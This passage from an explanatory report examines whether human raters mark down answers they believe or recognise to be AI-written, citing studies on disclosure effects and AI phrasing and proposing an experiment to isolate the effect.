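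These penalties may matter less in ordinary rating work, where models usually write both answers. If the rater knows this, any general distrust of AI lowers both ratings equally without affecting the choice between the answers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) also notes research in which distrust arose when people believed that only some of the texts were by AI. Scores for answers rated one at a time could still be lower, and a developer who mixes human-written answers into the set could bring the penalty back.

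### Recognisable AI style

Even without a label, a rater may recognise typical AI phrasing. If people distrust that phrasing, polish could lower an answer's rating instead of raising it. The evidence so far is suggestive at best.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) asked participants what they had based their judgements on. Writing style was a factor for 79%, and 64% had considered whether a post sounded like AI. Those who had considered this rated AI-altered posts as less trustworthy than human-written ones, while the rest rated them slightly higher. The correlation for trustworthiness was only −0.176, or about 3% of the variation. It also does not show that the phrasing caused the distrust, because people who already dislike AI may be the ones who look for signs of it.

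Readers' comments in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) suggest that people can admire a text's polish and still mark it down because AI was involved. One reader thought a text was well written but lowered its rating after learning of AI's part in it, because it then seemed to lack a soul. Others described a "mechanical" or unnatural style, but they commented after learning about the AI, so they may have noticed the style only in hindsight.

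Experience with AI could make raters either more or less trusting. *LLM or Human?* cites research in which people with more exposure to AI often trusted it more, while those with deeper technical knowledge could be more cautious. Most of the raters Bansal interviewed said they avoided using language models or blocked AI summaries because they knew how companies made them. Such raters may trust smooth AI prose less than a first-time reader would.

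A direct test would compare two equally readable versions of an answer, only one of which contains typical AI phrases. Researchers would tell all raters that a model wrote both and ask them to score accuracy. If the version with AI phrases scored lower, the phrasing would be the likely cause, since readability and stated authorship would be the same.
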